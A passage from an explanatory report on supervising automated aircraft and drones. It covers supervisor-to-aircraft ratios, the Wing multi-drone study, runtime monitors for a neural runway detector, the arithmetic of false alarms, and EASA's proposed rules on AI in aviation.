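Wisk and NASA wrote the scenarios together, including normal flights and emergencies. For example, an aircraft might have to abandon its approach and land somewhere else, and a supervisor might have to handle more than one emergency at a time. The teams measured how quickly supervisors answered calls and completed tasks, and how well they understood the situation. The teams also measured workload with NASA's Task Load Index, on which people rate factors such as mental demand, time pressure and effort, and with the Bedford scale, on which people rate how much spare capacity they have left.

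Wisk concluded that the ratio was feasible, but its announcement doesn't include the number of participants, workload scores or response times. The company also declined to tell Brinkmann how many flights it simulated at a time or per day. The result is therefore the developer's judgment, based on a test of its own staff and equipment.

The announcement also does not say whether any of the problems began without an alert. The emergencies that Wisk describes would normally come with a warning or a radio call, so they test diagnosis and response more than detection. Workload ratings would not show whether supervisors notice silent failures, because a supervisor who misses one has no extra work to do and may report a comfortable workload.

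NASA researchers at the Langley Research Center were more cautious in a paper presented in January 2026. Aerospace America reports that they flew five drones at once, each with its own supervisor, and then simulated one person watching several. Supervisors said they could not monitor multiple vehicles at once and would need automation to handle the routine work. The supervisors also worried about the amount of information when they saw still pictures of a display with ten vehicles. The researchers concluded that going from four vehicles to ten would "fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new display.

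A consultant who attended the presentation took this to mean that four was the practical limit. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, did not endorse any one number and told the magazine that the limit depends on what the supervisor has to do.

### Wing's pilots and a change in the wind

Pilots at the drone delivery company Wing already supervise many drones at once. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, tested six of these pilots in a simulator at one of Wing's training facilities. Each pilot supervised about 30 drones for an hour, then an average of 76 for another hour on the same day.

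The software assigns orders and flies the deliveries, so these pilots do not steer. In the experiment, their main decision was whether to pause the system so that no more drones took off. Written procedures required them to pause if a crewed aircraft came too low and too close, and the researchers also expected them to pause in bad weather.

The researchers used sensors on the pilots' bodies to estimate workload on a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more is overload. The average was about 29 with either number of drones, but a computer model had predicted 78 with the smaller number and 92 with the larger. Wisk's *Optimizing Human-System Interaction* (2025) explains that the company also uses software to predict its supervisors' workload before it tests people. The Wing result is a reason to give the human tests much more weight than the predictions.

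Adams and colleagues also tested the pilots' understanding with questions during each session. The pilots answered more than 92 percent correctly, and the researchers concluded that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that pilots perform worse with more drones.

One part of the experiment came unusually close to testing whether people notice an unannounced departure from the design conditions. About 52 minutes into each hour, the researchers replaced the airport weather report on the pilots' screens with one showing worse weather, without an alert. In the first session, the reported wind rose from 12 knots to 22. The report was a line of standard aviation code, so the main visible change was from "16012KT" to "17022KT".

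| Time after the change | Pilots who had not acted, first session |
|---|---|
| About 2 minutes | 4 of 6 |
| About 5½ minutes | 3 of 6 |

This result is easy to miss in the high overall score. In the first session, the six pilots answered 108 questions, most of them during periods when nothing had to change and "no" was the right answer. They got eight wrong, seven of them about the weather. On the 12 questions that tested whether they had reacted to the new weather, they scored 42 percent.

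The pilots spent most of their time on the map of crewed aircraft, as their job required, and usually understood what they saw there. When two crewed aircraft approached, five of the six pilots answered the question about them correctly in both sessions. In the first session, only 2 to 3 percent of the pilots' glances fell on the weather report. They missed a readable sign because they were looking at something else, as did the participants in the three-task laboratory experiments.

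In the second session, with more than twice as many drones, only one pilot had still not reacted at the later check. But by then every pilot had learned that the weather might change, so practice could have hidden a harmful effect of having more drones. The sample is also so small that four slow pilots out of six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 22 to 96 percent. The pilots used a plain text slide instead of Wing's normal weather tools, which may make a change easier to see.

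The number of aircraft may matter less than how much talking each one requires. Adams said at a July 2025 meeting that communication was the bigger driver of changes in workload and performance (m:N Working Group, *Meeting Summary*, 2025). In the experiment, Wing's pilots had only the researchers to talk to. A Wisk supervisor has to speak to air traffic control about each aircraft, so a pilot's comfortable workload with 76 delivery drones is weak evidence about the workload of a supervisor with three air taxis.

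### An attention budget

A simple calculation shows how the number of aircraft affects detection when there is no alert. Suppose a supervisor looks at each aircraft in turn for 10 seconds. With three aircraft, each one then goes unwatched for 20 seconds at a time. In general:

longest wait = (number of aircraft − 1) × seconds per look

A problem that begins at a random moment while the supervisor is looking elsewhere goes unseen for half as long on average. The last two columns of the table show the chance that the supervisor looks at the affected aircraft before time runs out. The time limits are the 3.7 seconds that the first MK30 took to fall in Oregon and the 55 seconds that another flew toward the crane in Arizona.

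| Aircraft | Longest wait | Average wait | Chance of a look within 3.7 seconds | Chance of a look within 55 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 seconds | 10 seconds | 46% | 100% |
| 10 | 90 seconds | 45 seconds | 14% | 65% |
| 30 | 290 seconds | 145 seconds | 5% | 22% |

Some problems begin while the supervisor is already looking at the aircraft affected. Counting the wait in those cases as zero reduces the average wait to about 7 seconds for three aircraft and 41 seconds for ten.

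These figures are optimistic because they assume a supervisor who never gets tired, never has to talk to a controller, needs no time to switch between aircraft, and recognizes every problem at a glance. A look at the falling drone would also have come too late to save it, and a look at the drone approaching the crane would have helped only if the screen showed the crane. In other ways the figures are too pessimistic, since a good display can show several aircraft together and an alert can direct the supervisor to the one in trouble.

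Looking at each of 76 drones for 10 seconds would take more than 12 minutes, so nobody could supervise a fleet that size by checking drones one at a time. Wing's pilots instead watch for things that affect many drones at once, such as weather and other air traffic.

Problems can also overlap. Suppose each aircraft needs the supervisor's full attention 2 percent of the time, at random times. While the supervisor is dealing with one of three aircraft, there is a 4 percent chance that at least one of the others needs help too. With ten aircraft, the chance is 17 percent. A storm or a software fault would make overlaps more likely, because it can affect all the aircraft at once.

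Under NASA's plan for its own flights at Langley, a supervisor deals with this by handing a troubled aircraft to a colleague. The m:N Working Group, which studies how a few people can operate many aircraft, describes this as handing off "unhealthy" aircraft so that one person can concentrate on the problem. The handoff works only if someone has already noticed that the aircraft is unhealthy and a colleague is free.

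### Removing a pilot from the airliner cockpit

Airlines have considered a smaller reduction, from two pilots to one. In a study commissioned by EASA, the European regulator, Dutch and German aerospace researchers assessed the risks of two versions of this idea (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*). In *extended minimum crew operations* (eMCOs), two pilots are on board, but one rests during the cruise while the other flies alone. In *single-pilot operations* (SiPOs), there is one pilot for the whole flight.

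According to AIN (2025), the study concluded that an equal level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the risks that today's technology could not adequately reduce, including a pilot becoming incapacitated, tired or drowsy, and the loss of cross-checking between pilots. EASA wants more research and new cockpit technology before it recommends going ahead.

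Losing cross-checking is the risk that most directly affects detection. A second pilot can compare instruments, question a decision and notice what the first has missed, as happened on Lion Air Flight 043. A lone pilot can still compare instruments but has nobody to prompt them to do it.

The study's conclusion is limited to what researchers can demonstrate. It doesn't prove that one pilot is less safe or estimate how many more problems a lone pilot would miss. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, goes further, arguing that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety. Its members' jobs are at stake, but that doesn't make the cross-checking argument wrong.

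The European finding does not automatically apply to air taxis or parcel drones. The study used existing two-person cockpits as its reference, whereas Wisk is designing its aircraft and control station for remote supervision from the start. A parcel drone also puts far fewer lives at risk than an airliner. But at Wisk's ratio, each aircraft has only a sixth as many supervisors as an airliner has pilots, so the company has more to demonstrate.

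### What US rules expect of a supervisor

The FAA's ordinary rule for small drones, Part 107, requires the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight and bars one person from flying several at once, unless the FAA grants a waiver. Delivery companies need separate permission to go beyond these limits. Amazon's flights in Arizona operated under Part 135, the rule for charter and small cargo airlines, with an FAA exemption.

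In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. On the ground, an *operations supervisor* would be responsible for the safety of the whole operation, and a *flight coordinator* would oversee the flights and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The aircraft would fly automatically, and the coordinator would give simple commands instead of steering. The proposal therefore relies mainly on the aircraft and its maker for safe flight, with the coordinator as a backup.

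Part 108 was still a proposal in November 2025. By then the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, had cited the Arizona crashes in its response to the FAA. According to FLYING, the association argued that two drones hitting the same obstacle within minutes pointed to "a systemic problem" that the FAA had to examine.

### The case for leaving it to the aircraft

Drone companies have an economic reason to want fewer supervisors. Amazon aims to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030. If each flight took 15 minutes and the flights were spread evenly over 12 hours a day, about 28,500 drones would be in the air at once. Amazon would need about 28,500 supervisors on duty if each supervised one drone, or about 375 if each supervised 76, as in the Wing experiment.

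They also have a safety argument. Adams and colleagues write that highly automated systems such as Wing's can respond to unexpected events quickly and predictably, without human help. On this view, how many drones one person can watch is the wrong question, because the drones should not depend on anyone watching. The Oregon crashes support part of this argument, since only better sensors or software, and not a person on the ground, could have saved a drone that was less than four seconds from impact.

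If Amazon's MK30 drone meets unexpected weather, an obstacle or other air traffic, or if several of its systems fail, it is designed to make an automatic *safe contingent landing*, in which it switches to vertical flight, scans the ground for a clear spot and lands there. On November 18, 2025, an MK30 hit an internet cable and damaged its propellers while climbing away from a customer's backyard in Waco, Texas. FLYING reports that it then made a safe contingent landing and that nobody was hurt.

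The function has also failed in a test. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) on a February 2025 accident at Pendleton, Amazon staff placed a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above an MK30 to test its automatic landing. The test ended in a collision that substantially damaged the MK30.

The bigger difficulty is that the aircraft can only handle a problem that it detects. In Oregon, the MK30s' software detected no problem because it relied on the false height. In Arizona, two drones designed to respond to obstacles flew into a stationary crane on a clear morning. In Waco, the drone began its automatic landing only after it had hit the cable.

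One advantage of a fleet over a single aircraft is that the first failure can serve as a warning for the rest. The Oregon crashes were four minutes apart and the Arizona collisions nine, which is long enough for a person to act. A computer could act in a second by holding every departure when a drone disappears without explanation. This rule would also cause false alarms. If a fleet made 1,000 flights a day and one flight in 1,000 lost its data link harmlessly, the rule would stop deliveries about once a day, and somebody would have to decide each time whether it was safe to restart.

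## Machine monitors and Europe's draft rules: giving the noticing to software

Amazon's drones could respond only to problems that their software detected. A *runtime monitor* is software built to detect such problems by checking during flight whether another component is still within its assumed conditions or still giving safe outputs. It can examine every camera image without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. In late 2025, Europe's regulator proposed its first rules for AI in aviation, which cover both the limits of AI systems and the people who oversee them.

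### Three ways to check a landing network

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, by engineers at Thales and several French research laboratories, sorts monitors into three kinds and tests one of each on landing by camera. A neural network drew a rectangle around the runway in each picture, which other software could use to work out the aircraft's position. The researchers trained the network on 6,410 artificial pictures of 22 runways, made with Google Earth Studio, and tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 other runways.

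A rectangle counted as correct if its overlap with the true one was at least 70 percent of the area the two covered together. A rectangle of the right size fails if it is shifted sideways by more than about 18 percent of its width. The standard is strict, so not every error in the results would endanger an aircraft.

A *domain monitor* checks whether the aircraft is inside the operational design domain (ODD), the listed conditions for which engineers designed the network. The experiment's monitor was meant to take the aircraft's position and attitude from other sensors, such as satellite navigation, and compare them with fixed limits. The aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and no more than 4 degrees to either side. Three more limits covered bank, pitch and heading. These rules are simple enough for engineers to verify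 and a regulator to certify.

But a domain monitor misses any condition it can't measure. The domain in this experiment also required clear daylight, good weather, distinctive runway markings and an unobstructed view. The pictures came with no record of weather or lighting, so the monitor checked only the aircraft's position and attitude, and would have accepted a landing in thick fog.

A *distribution monitor* looks for inputs unlike the training data, called out-of-distribution inputs. This one reduced each picture to four numbers: brightness, color strength, amount of edge detail, and entropy, a measure of how varied the pixels are. The researchers measured how each number was distributed across the training pictures and set cutoffs at the extremes, such as the most extreme 1 percent. The monitor rejected a picture if any number fell beyond its cutoff. This simple check can easily miss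 unfamiliar content in a picture that looks ordinary overall. For example, a truck parked on the runway would probably barely change the four numbers.

The third kind, which the researchers call an *out-of-model-scope* monitor, looks for signs that the network itself is making an error. During training, the researchers recorded the values in the network's last layer each time it found a runway correctly. They grouped similar records and gave each group a "box", which is a permitted range for every value. In operation, the monitor rejects a detection whose values fall outside all the boxes. It misses errors that produce the same internal values as a correct detection.

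### What the monitors caught

Without a monitor, the network was wrong on 20.2 percent of the test pictures. The first three columns of figures below are shares of all the pictures, and the last column is the share of each monitor's rejections where the network was wrong.

| Monitor | Wrong but accepted | Wrong and rejected | Right but rejected | Rejections that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
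| None | 20.2% | 0% | 0% | |
| Domain | 15.6% | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Distribution | 16.1% | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Model scope | 16.2% | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 10.5% | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the three monitors caught nearly half of the errors. That total was close to the sum of their separate results, so they mostly caught different errors. This supports the researchers' main argument that a system needs all three kinds.

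In the last column, however, the domain and distribution monitors do only slightly better than chance. If a monitor rejected pictures at random, 20 percent of its rejections would be justified, because the network was wrong on 20 percent of all pictures. All three monitors together rejected 41 percent of the pictures, and the network was still wrong on 18 percent of those they accepted. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from using the network less, rather than from choosing better when to use it.

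In the test of the domain monitor, the network was wrong on about 22 percent of the pictures taken outside the permitted positions and about 20 percent of those taken inside them. Knowing that the aircraft had left its listed domain therefore barely helped to predict whether the network was making a mistake. Rejecting the pictures from outside can still be right, since nobody has shown that the network is safe there, but a pilot who got the alert and then saw a correct runway detection would learn to discount the alert.

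The researchers chose simple monitors to illustrate the three kinds, and better ones may separate good pictures from bad much more accurately. They conclude that such monitors still reject too many good pictures to be used in safety-critical systems.

### Fog, frost and noise

In a second experiment, the researchers degraded the same pictures in five ways, each at three strengths, to imitate bad weather and faulty cameras. They left the recorded position and attitude unchanged, so the domain monitor could not detect the damage. The table shows the results at medium strength.

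| Damage | Network wrong | Pictures the distribution monitor rejected | Errors it caught | Errors the model-scope monitor caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too bright | 45% | 98% | 99% | 28% |
| Out of focus | 42% | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| Fog | 26% | 79% | 76% | 22% |
| Frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 16% | 16% |
| Random noise | 60% | 100% | 100% | 6% |

The distribution monitor rejected every blurred or noisy picture, so it caught all the network's errors on them. In heavy fog it rejected 95 percent of pictures, although the network was right on 71 percent. The researchers think a high rejection rate is acceptable in such conditions because they are rare. That is reasonable for a broken camera, but a monitor that hands the landing back to a pilot in fog does so when the pilot can see least.

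The distribution monitor failed to detect moderate frosted blur, the effect of looking through frosted glass. It rejected 19 percent of the frosted pictures, the same share as of the undamaged ones, although the network's error rate had nearly doubled. Frosting may have rearranged the detail without much changing the four numbers. Anyone looking at the camera picture would see the frost at once, but a pilot looking through a clean windscreen would not.

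The model-scope monitor did best of the three on ordinary pictures but badly on damaged ones, because it depends on the network's internal values, which the damage also disturbs. The researchers therefore recommend checking the picture first and then the network's behavior.

All these figures are for single pictures. An approach from 3 nautical miles at 140 knots lasts about 77 seconds, so a camera taking ten pictures a second would take about 770. Designers would need a rule for when rejected pictures trigger an alert, such as a certain number in a row. Consecutive pictures are nearly identical, so a monitor that wrongly rejects one will often reject the next. For that reason, nobody can calculate the rate of false alarms per landing from these results alone.

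### Handing control to a simpler system

A monitor that only sounds an alert leaves the response to a person. *Runtime assurance* automates the response too. A complex controller, such as one that uses a neural network, normally flies the aircraft, with a simpler one that engineers can test and analyze thoroughly as a backup. When the monitor trips, a switch gives control to the backup. The safety argument then depends on the monitor, the switch and the backup, so engineers no longer have to prove that the complex controller is always right.

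The monitor must trip while the backup can still prevent an accident. For an aircraft steering along a runway, the latest safe moment comes from a subtraction:

latest trip point = distance to the edge − drift during the delay − drift while the backup straightens the aircraft

In the earlier example, an aircraft moves at 60 meters per second along a runway 45 meters wide. Its outer wheels are 3 meters from its middle, so it can move 19.5 meters sideways from the centerline before a wheel leaves the runway. Suppose detection and switching to the backup take half a second, and the backup turns the nose back by 1 degree per second.

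| Heading error | Drift during the delay | Drift while straightening | Latest trip point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | 1.0 meters | 2.1 meters | 16.4 meters from the centerline |
| 5 degrees | 2.6 meters | 13.1 meters | 3.8 meters from the centerline |

A fixed limit of 10 meters would be stricter than necessary in the first case and would make the monitor act far too late in the second. The monitor therefore has to consider heading as well as position, and at 5 degrees it must act while the aircraft is still close to the middle of the runway. A person would find it hard to judge this limit by eye, but a computer can recalculate it many times a second.

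The calculation also assumes that the monitor has the aircraft's true position. If the monitor used the network's own estimate, which would place the aircraft on the centerline, it would never trip. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* states that conventional safety monitors work well when engineers can measure the state of the system and identify the hazards, but that for tasks such as interpreting pictures, "no straightforward alternative exists" to neural networks. Comparing three cameras would not help if darkness caused the same error in all of them. Satellite navigation or a radio beam could provide the position where they are available and accurate enough.

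If such a source is always available, why does the aircraft need the network? One reason is that a backup can do a smaller job. On final approach, it may only need to abandon the landing and climb away, which it can do without knowing where the runway markings are. An aircraft slowing down after touchdown has no such simple escape, so its backup needs a good independent estimate of position.

Runtime assurance suits cases where an aircraft leaves its design conditions and a person would have only seconds to react. But a person who can override the backup can also interrupt a recovery that is working, as when a Watchkeeper pilot cut the engine during an automatic climb.

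### From searching to judging

Without an alert, a pilot has to keep checking the instruments, because any of them might be wrong at any moment, and most checks find nothing. With an alert, the pilot knows when to look and may know where, but then has to judge whether the alert is right, which can also be hard.

Consider a monitor that catches 99 percent of departures from the design conditions and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of normal landings. Suppose a departure occurs once in 10,000 landings. In a million landings:

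| | Landings | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Departure | 100 | 99 |
| Normal | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts are right, or about 1 percent. The monitor is 99 percent accurate on both kinds of landing, but normal landings are so much more common that their few false alarms swamp the real ones. The general formula is:

share of alerts that are right = (d × h) ÷ (d × h + (1 − d) × f)

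Here *d* is the share of landings with a departure, *h* is the share of departures that the monitor catches, and *f* is the share of normal landings with a false alarm. Reducing *f* changes the answer a lot, while raising *h* from 99 to 100 percent makes almost no difference.

| False alarms on normal landings | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
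| 1 in 100,000 | 91% |

A pilot who makes 300 landings a year would get about three false alarms a year and meet a real departure from the design conditions once in 33 years on average. After 33 years, the pilot would have seen about a hundred false alarms, and more than a third of pilots would not yet have seen a correct alarm. A remote supervisor would gain experience faster. If each of 76 delivery drones landed twice an hour, the supervisor would get a false alarm about every 40 minutes and a real departure about every 66 hours. The supervisor could learn from events this frequent, but the false alarms could become a nuisance.

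An alert that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. Suppose that 99 alerts in 100 are false, and that one in ten real departures from the design conditions would destroy the aircraft if nobody acted. Ignoring an alert would then carry a risk of about one in 1,000, which is enormous by aviation standards. Abandoning the landing is much safer than that, so pilots should do it every time. If the response were itself dangerous, like shutting down an engine near the ground, the same alert might not justify it. More false alarms are therefore acceptable when the response is safe and causes little disruption.

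However, an airline with 100,000 landings a year would make about 1,000 needless go-arounds, nearly three a day, with extra fuel, delay and work for air traffic control. This would create pressure to let pilots check each alert before going around.

Suppose a pilot who checks each alert confirms 90 percent of the real ones and dismisses 95 percent of the false ones. In a million landings, the pilot would act on about 89 real alerts and 500 false ones. Needless go-arounds would fall by a factor of 20, but crew and monitor together would catch 89 percent of departures instead of 99. It is uncertain how well pilots would judge alerts in practice. In the ship simulation that Gawron reviews, false alarms slowed students' problem solving.

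Whether a pilot can check an alert also depends on the kind of monitor. If a domain monitor reports that the aircraft is more than 4 degrees to one side of the runway, the pilot can compare that with other instruments. A pilot told by a distribution monitor that entropy is unusual can look outside and see an ordinary runway, which neither confirms nor refutes the alert. An alert based on the network's internal values is even harder to check. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* calls rules based on such values "opaque and uninformative" from the point of view of system safety. For these last two kinds of monitor, an automatic response makes more sense than asking the pilot to judge the alert.

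The monitor in the example also misses one departure in 100, or one per million landings. With two-hour flights, that is one departure without an alert every two million flight hours. The crew could miss no more than one in 500 of these if catastrophes are to be kept to one per billion flight hours. This again assumes that every missed departure is fatal. The limit is 20 times as lenient as the one in 10,000 in the runway example, but the crew would have to meet it without an alert to prompt them to look.

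### The European proposal

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI on November 10, 2025, as Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. They respond to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. EASA describes the proposal as a set of "detailed specifications" on trustworthiness and expects it to maintain the present level of safety. Its standards are general, and a second proposal is meant to apply them to particular fields, such as aircraft design and air traffic control.

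Neither proposal was law in late 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the comment period on the first had closed in March, but EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and the second was still to come.

At a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that same month, EASA (2026) said it wants evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". It suggests that authorities ask an applicant where the limits of that domain lie, which uses should be ruled out, and how the design and training prepare people to handle alerts and override the system. It also suggests asking, "Is the expected human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations?" Boeing relied on an unrealistic role for pilots when it designed MCAS. EASA adds that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and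 that the human needs a workable role, with alerting, override and a way to recover. These questions are meant for early discussions and are not legal requirements. They do not specify how often a person may miss a problem or how long the person should have to respond.

EASA also asks how an operator will detect declining performance or changes in the data after a system enters service. This monitoring uses records from many flights, so it could reveal a slow decline that no single crew would notice. It would come too late to help an aircraft already heading for the edge of the runway.

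A developer has to define the domain before anything can monitor it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) quotes EASA's guidance that the domain must also serve as "a framework for the selection, collection, and preparation of the data". So the same list of conditions determines which pictures the engineers collect, what the network learns and what the monitor checks. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to draw up the list.

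EASA's guidelines also require developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the domain (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*). That would be demanding for the landing experiment, whose domain monitor had six measurements. Dividing each into ten intervals would give a million combinations, and the 7,868 pictures available for training and tuning the network could fill less than 1 percent of them. Adding ten kinds of weather and ten kinds of light would raise the number to 100 million.

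### Oversight at each level

EASA distinguishes four levels of AI by what is left for the human user to do. The right-hand column below shows what each level implies for noticing that an aircraft has left its design conditions.

| Level | What the AI does | Who can notice a departure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyzes information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Whoever later relies on the information |
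| 1 | Supports a person's analysis or decisions | The person, who must judge whether to trust the advice |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | A supervisor, who must notice in time to override it |
| 3 | Runs an operation with limited or no human intervention in real time | Mainly the software |

The first proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, which are Levels 1 and 2. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on the drone-regulation website 120magl, adds that the proposal excludes systems that continue to learn in operation or whose failure could be catastrophic. If that is right, the proposal would not cover the runway-alignment system even with a pilot supervising it, because Paul and colleagues rated a failure as catastrophic at both levels of automation they considered.

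Excluding the most dangerous systems is a cautious start, but it relies on accurate severity ratings. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major" because it expected pilots to counter it. If the European rules also let applicants count on the crew when rating a failure, an optimistic assumption about what people will notice might admit a system that is too dangerous for the scheme.

120magl reports that the proposal calls for risk assessments with five grades of hazard. It also calls for designs that explain their outputs to the user, support a shared understanding of the situation and help people manage errors. Explanations would help most at Level 1, where a person has time to read them. A supervisor with ten seconds before the aircraft leaves the runway could act on a short message such as "outside tested conditions, take over", but would not have time for an account of the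 network's reasoning.

Work on systems without a supervisor has begun separately. On June 3, 2026, EASA published a draft of the third issue of its concept paper on AI, which extends its technical guidance to Level 3. In these operations, the human user may be "either remotely present, or not present" (EASA, 2026). The draft was open for comments until August 12. Like the earlier concept papers, it prepares for future rules but is not itself a rule. In the second issue, EASA said its objectives were not yet "definitive or detailed guidance" and listed the limits on how well humans can understand machine-learning behavior among the challenges to be solved.

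### Boeing's taxiing project and the limits of transparency

EASA has also worked on a practical example with Boeing, whose experimental TaxiNet network steered badly when the aircraft's own shadow crossed the image. An automatic taxiing system is one of the worked cases in the second concept paper. At an EASA conference in August 2025, four speakers presented a joint investigation of "an auto-taxiing AI-based system" called BEACON. The agenda lists one of them on the panel that followed, about human oversight of Level 3 systems (EASA, 2025).

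Taxiing is a sensible place to begin because an aircraft moving at walking or cycling speed gives a supervisor far more time than one that has just touched down. 120magl gives automated taxiing as an example of a system that might belong in the middle of the five hazard grades.

Anyone supervising a system needs to know something about how it works. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the challenges the European proposal addresses include transparency and human oversight. The two are connected, because a pilot cannot sensibly accept or reject a warning without some idea of what caused it.

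However, transparency would not make pilots reliable monitors. A pilot who understood exactly how the runway network worked still could not tell from the windscreen view that a shadow was about to cause an error. Rejecting opaque systems would avoid the problem but give up any safety benefits they bring. EASA maintains that some AI applications reduce existing risks or allow safety improvements that conventional methods cannot achieve.

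### Blind spots that software inherits

People write the list of conditions that a domain monitor checks, and they can leave some out. If they forgot that airfields can lie below sea level, or that shadows move, neither the network nor the monitor will be designed to handle it, and the lack of a warning may reassure the crew. Even conditions that designers did list can be missed, as the weather and daylight requirements were in the landing experiment. When the researchers checked their dataset against their own domain, they found only 64 percent of the pictures supplied for training were inside it, and they had to remove the rest.

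Deriving the limits from recorded data avoids some of this. Christensen and colleagues propose a method that starts from conditions the system has already met, each a point described by parameters such as altitude and speed. Every point gives its surroundings an *affinity*, which is 1 at the point itself and falls toward 0 with distance. The method combines the affinities from all the points:

combined affinity = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₙ)

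If two recorded points give a new condition affinities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the others are too far away to matter, the combined value is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The condition counts as inside the domain if this value reaches a threshold. This method accounts for dependencies between parameters without anyone having to write them down. If the recorded flights include high speeds only at high altitudes, a high speed near the ground will lie far from every point, even though the speed and the altitude are each within their own limits.

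Engineers use data set aside for the purpose to set the threshold, choosing what share of acceptable conditions the monitor may wrongly exclude. A share that seems strict may still produce far too many false alarms in service. At 1 percent, as in the example above, the monitor raises about a hundred false alarms for every real one.

The data still cannot reveal a parameter that nobody recorded. In Kaakai and colleagues' example, a network responded incorrectly on a warm day because air temperature was not among the listed parameters. A method that used only altitude and speed would classify that flight as familiar, however many flights it was trained on.

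A more powerful monitor, such as a second neural network that examines the whole picture, might pick up features that nobody listed. Christensen and colleagues deliberately excluded such detectors from their method. A learned detector would need its own training and safety case and therefore, they argue, its own ODD. Somebody would then have to work out what happens when the monitor itself is outside the conditions it was designed for. A simple monitor avoids this problem, but the frosted pictures show how much it can miss.

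People also miss things, though often not the same things as a software monitor. A pilot may hear on the radio that the previous aircraft had trouble, see a truck approaching the runway, or remember that a mechanic replaced a sensor that morning. A monitor that receives only camera pictures and the aircraft's position has none of this information. Combining the two helps most when they fail for different reasons, but darkness or fog can cause both to fail at once.

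Runtime assurance can use what people know without making them judge every alert. The monitor can trigger the backup without human approval, and a person who sees something wrong can also trigger it with a single command, without diagnosing the problem. Because either is enough to start the recovery, the crew can add to the monitor's detections but can't cancel them. This works only if the command starts an action that is safe even when the person is mistaken, such as climbing away for another approach. It would not work if the command stopped the engine.
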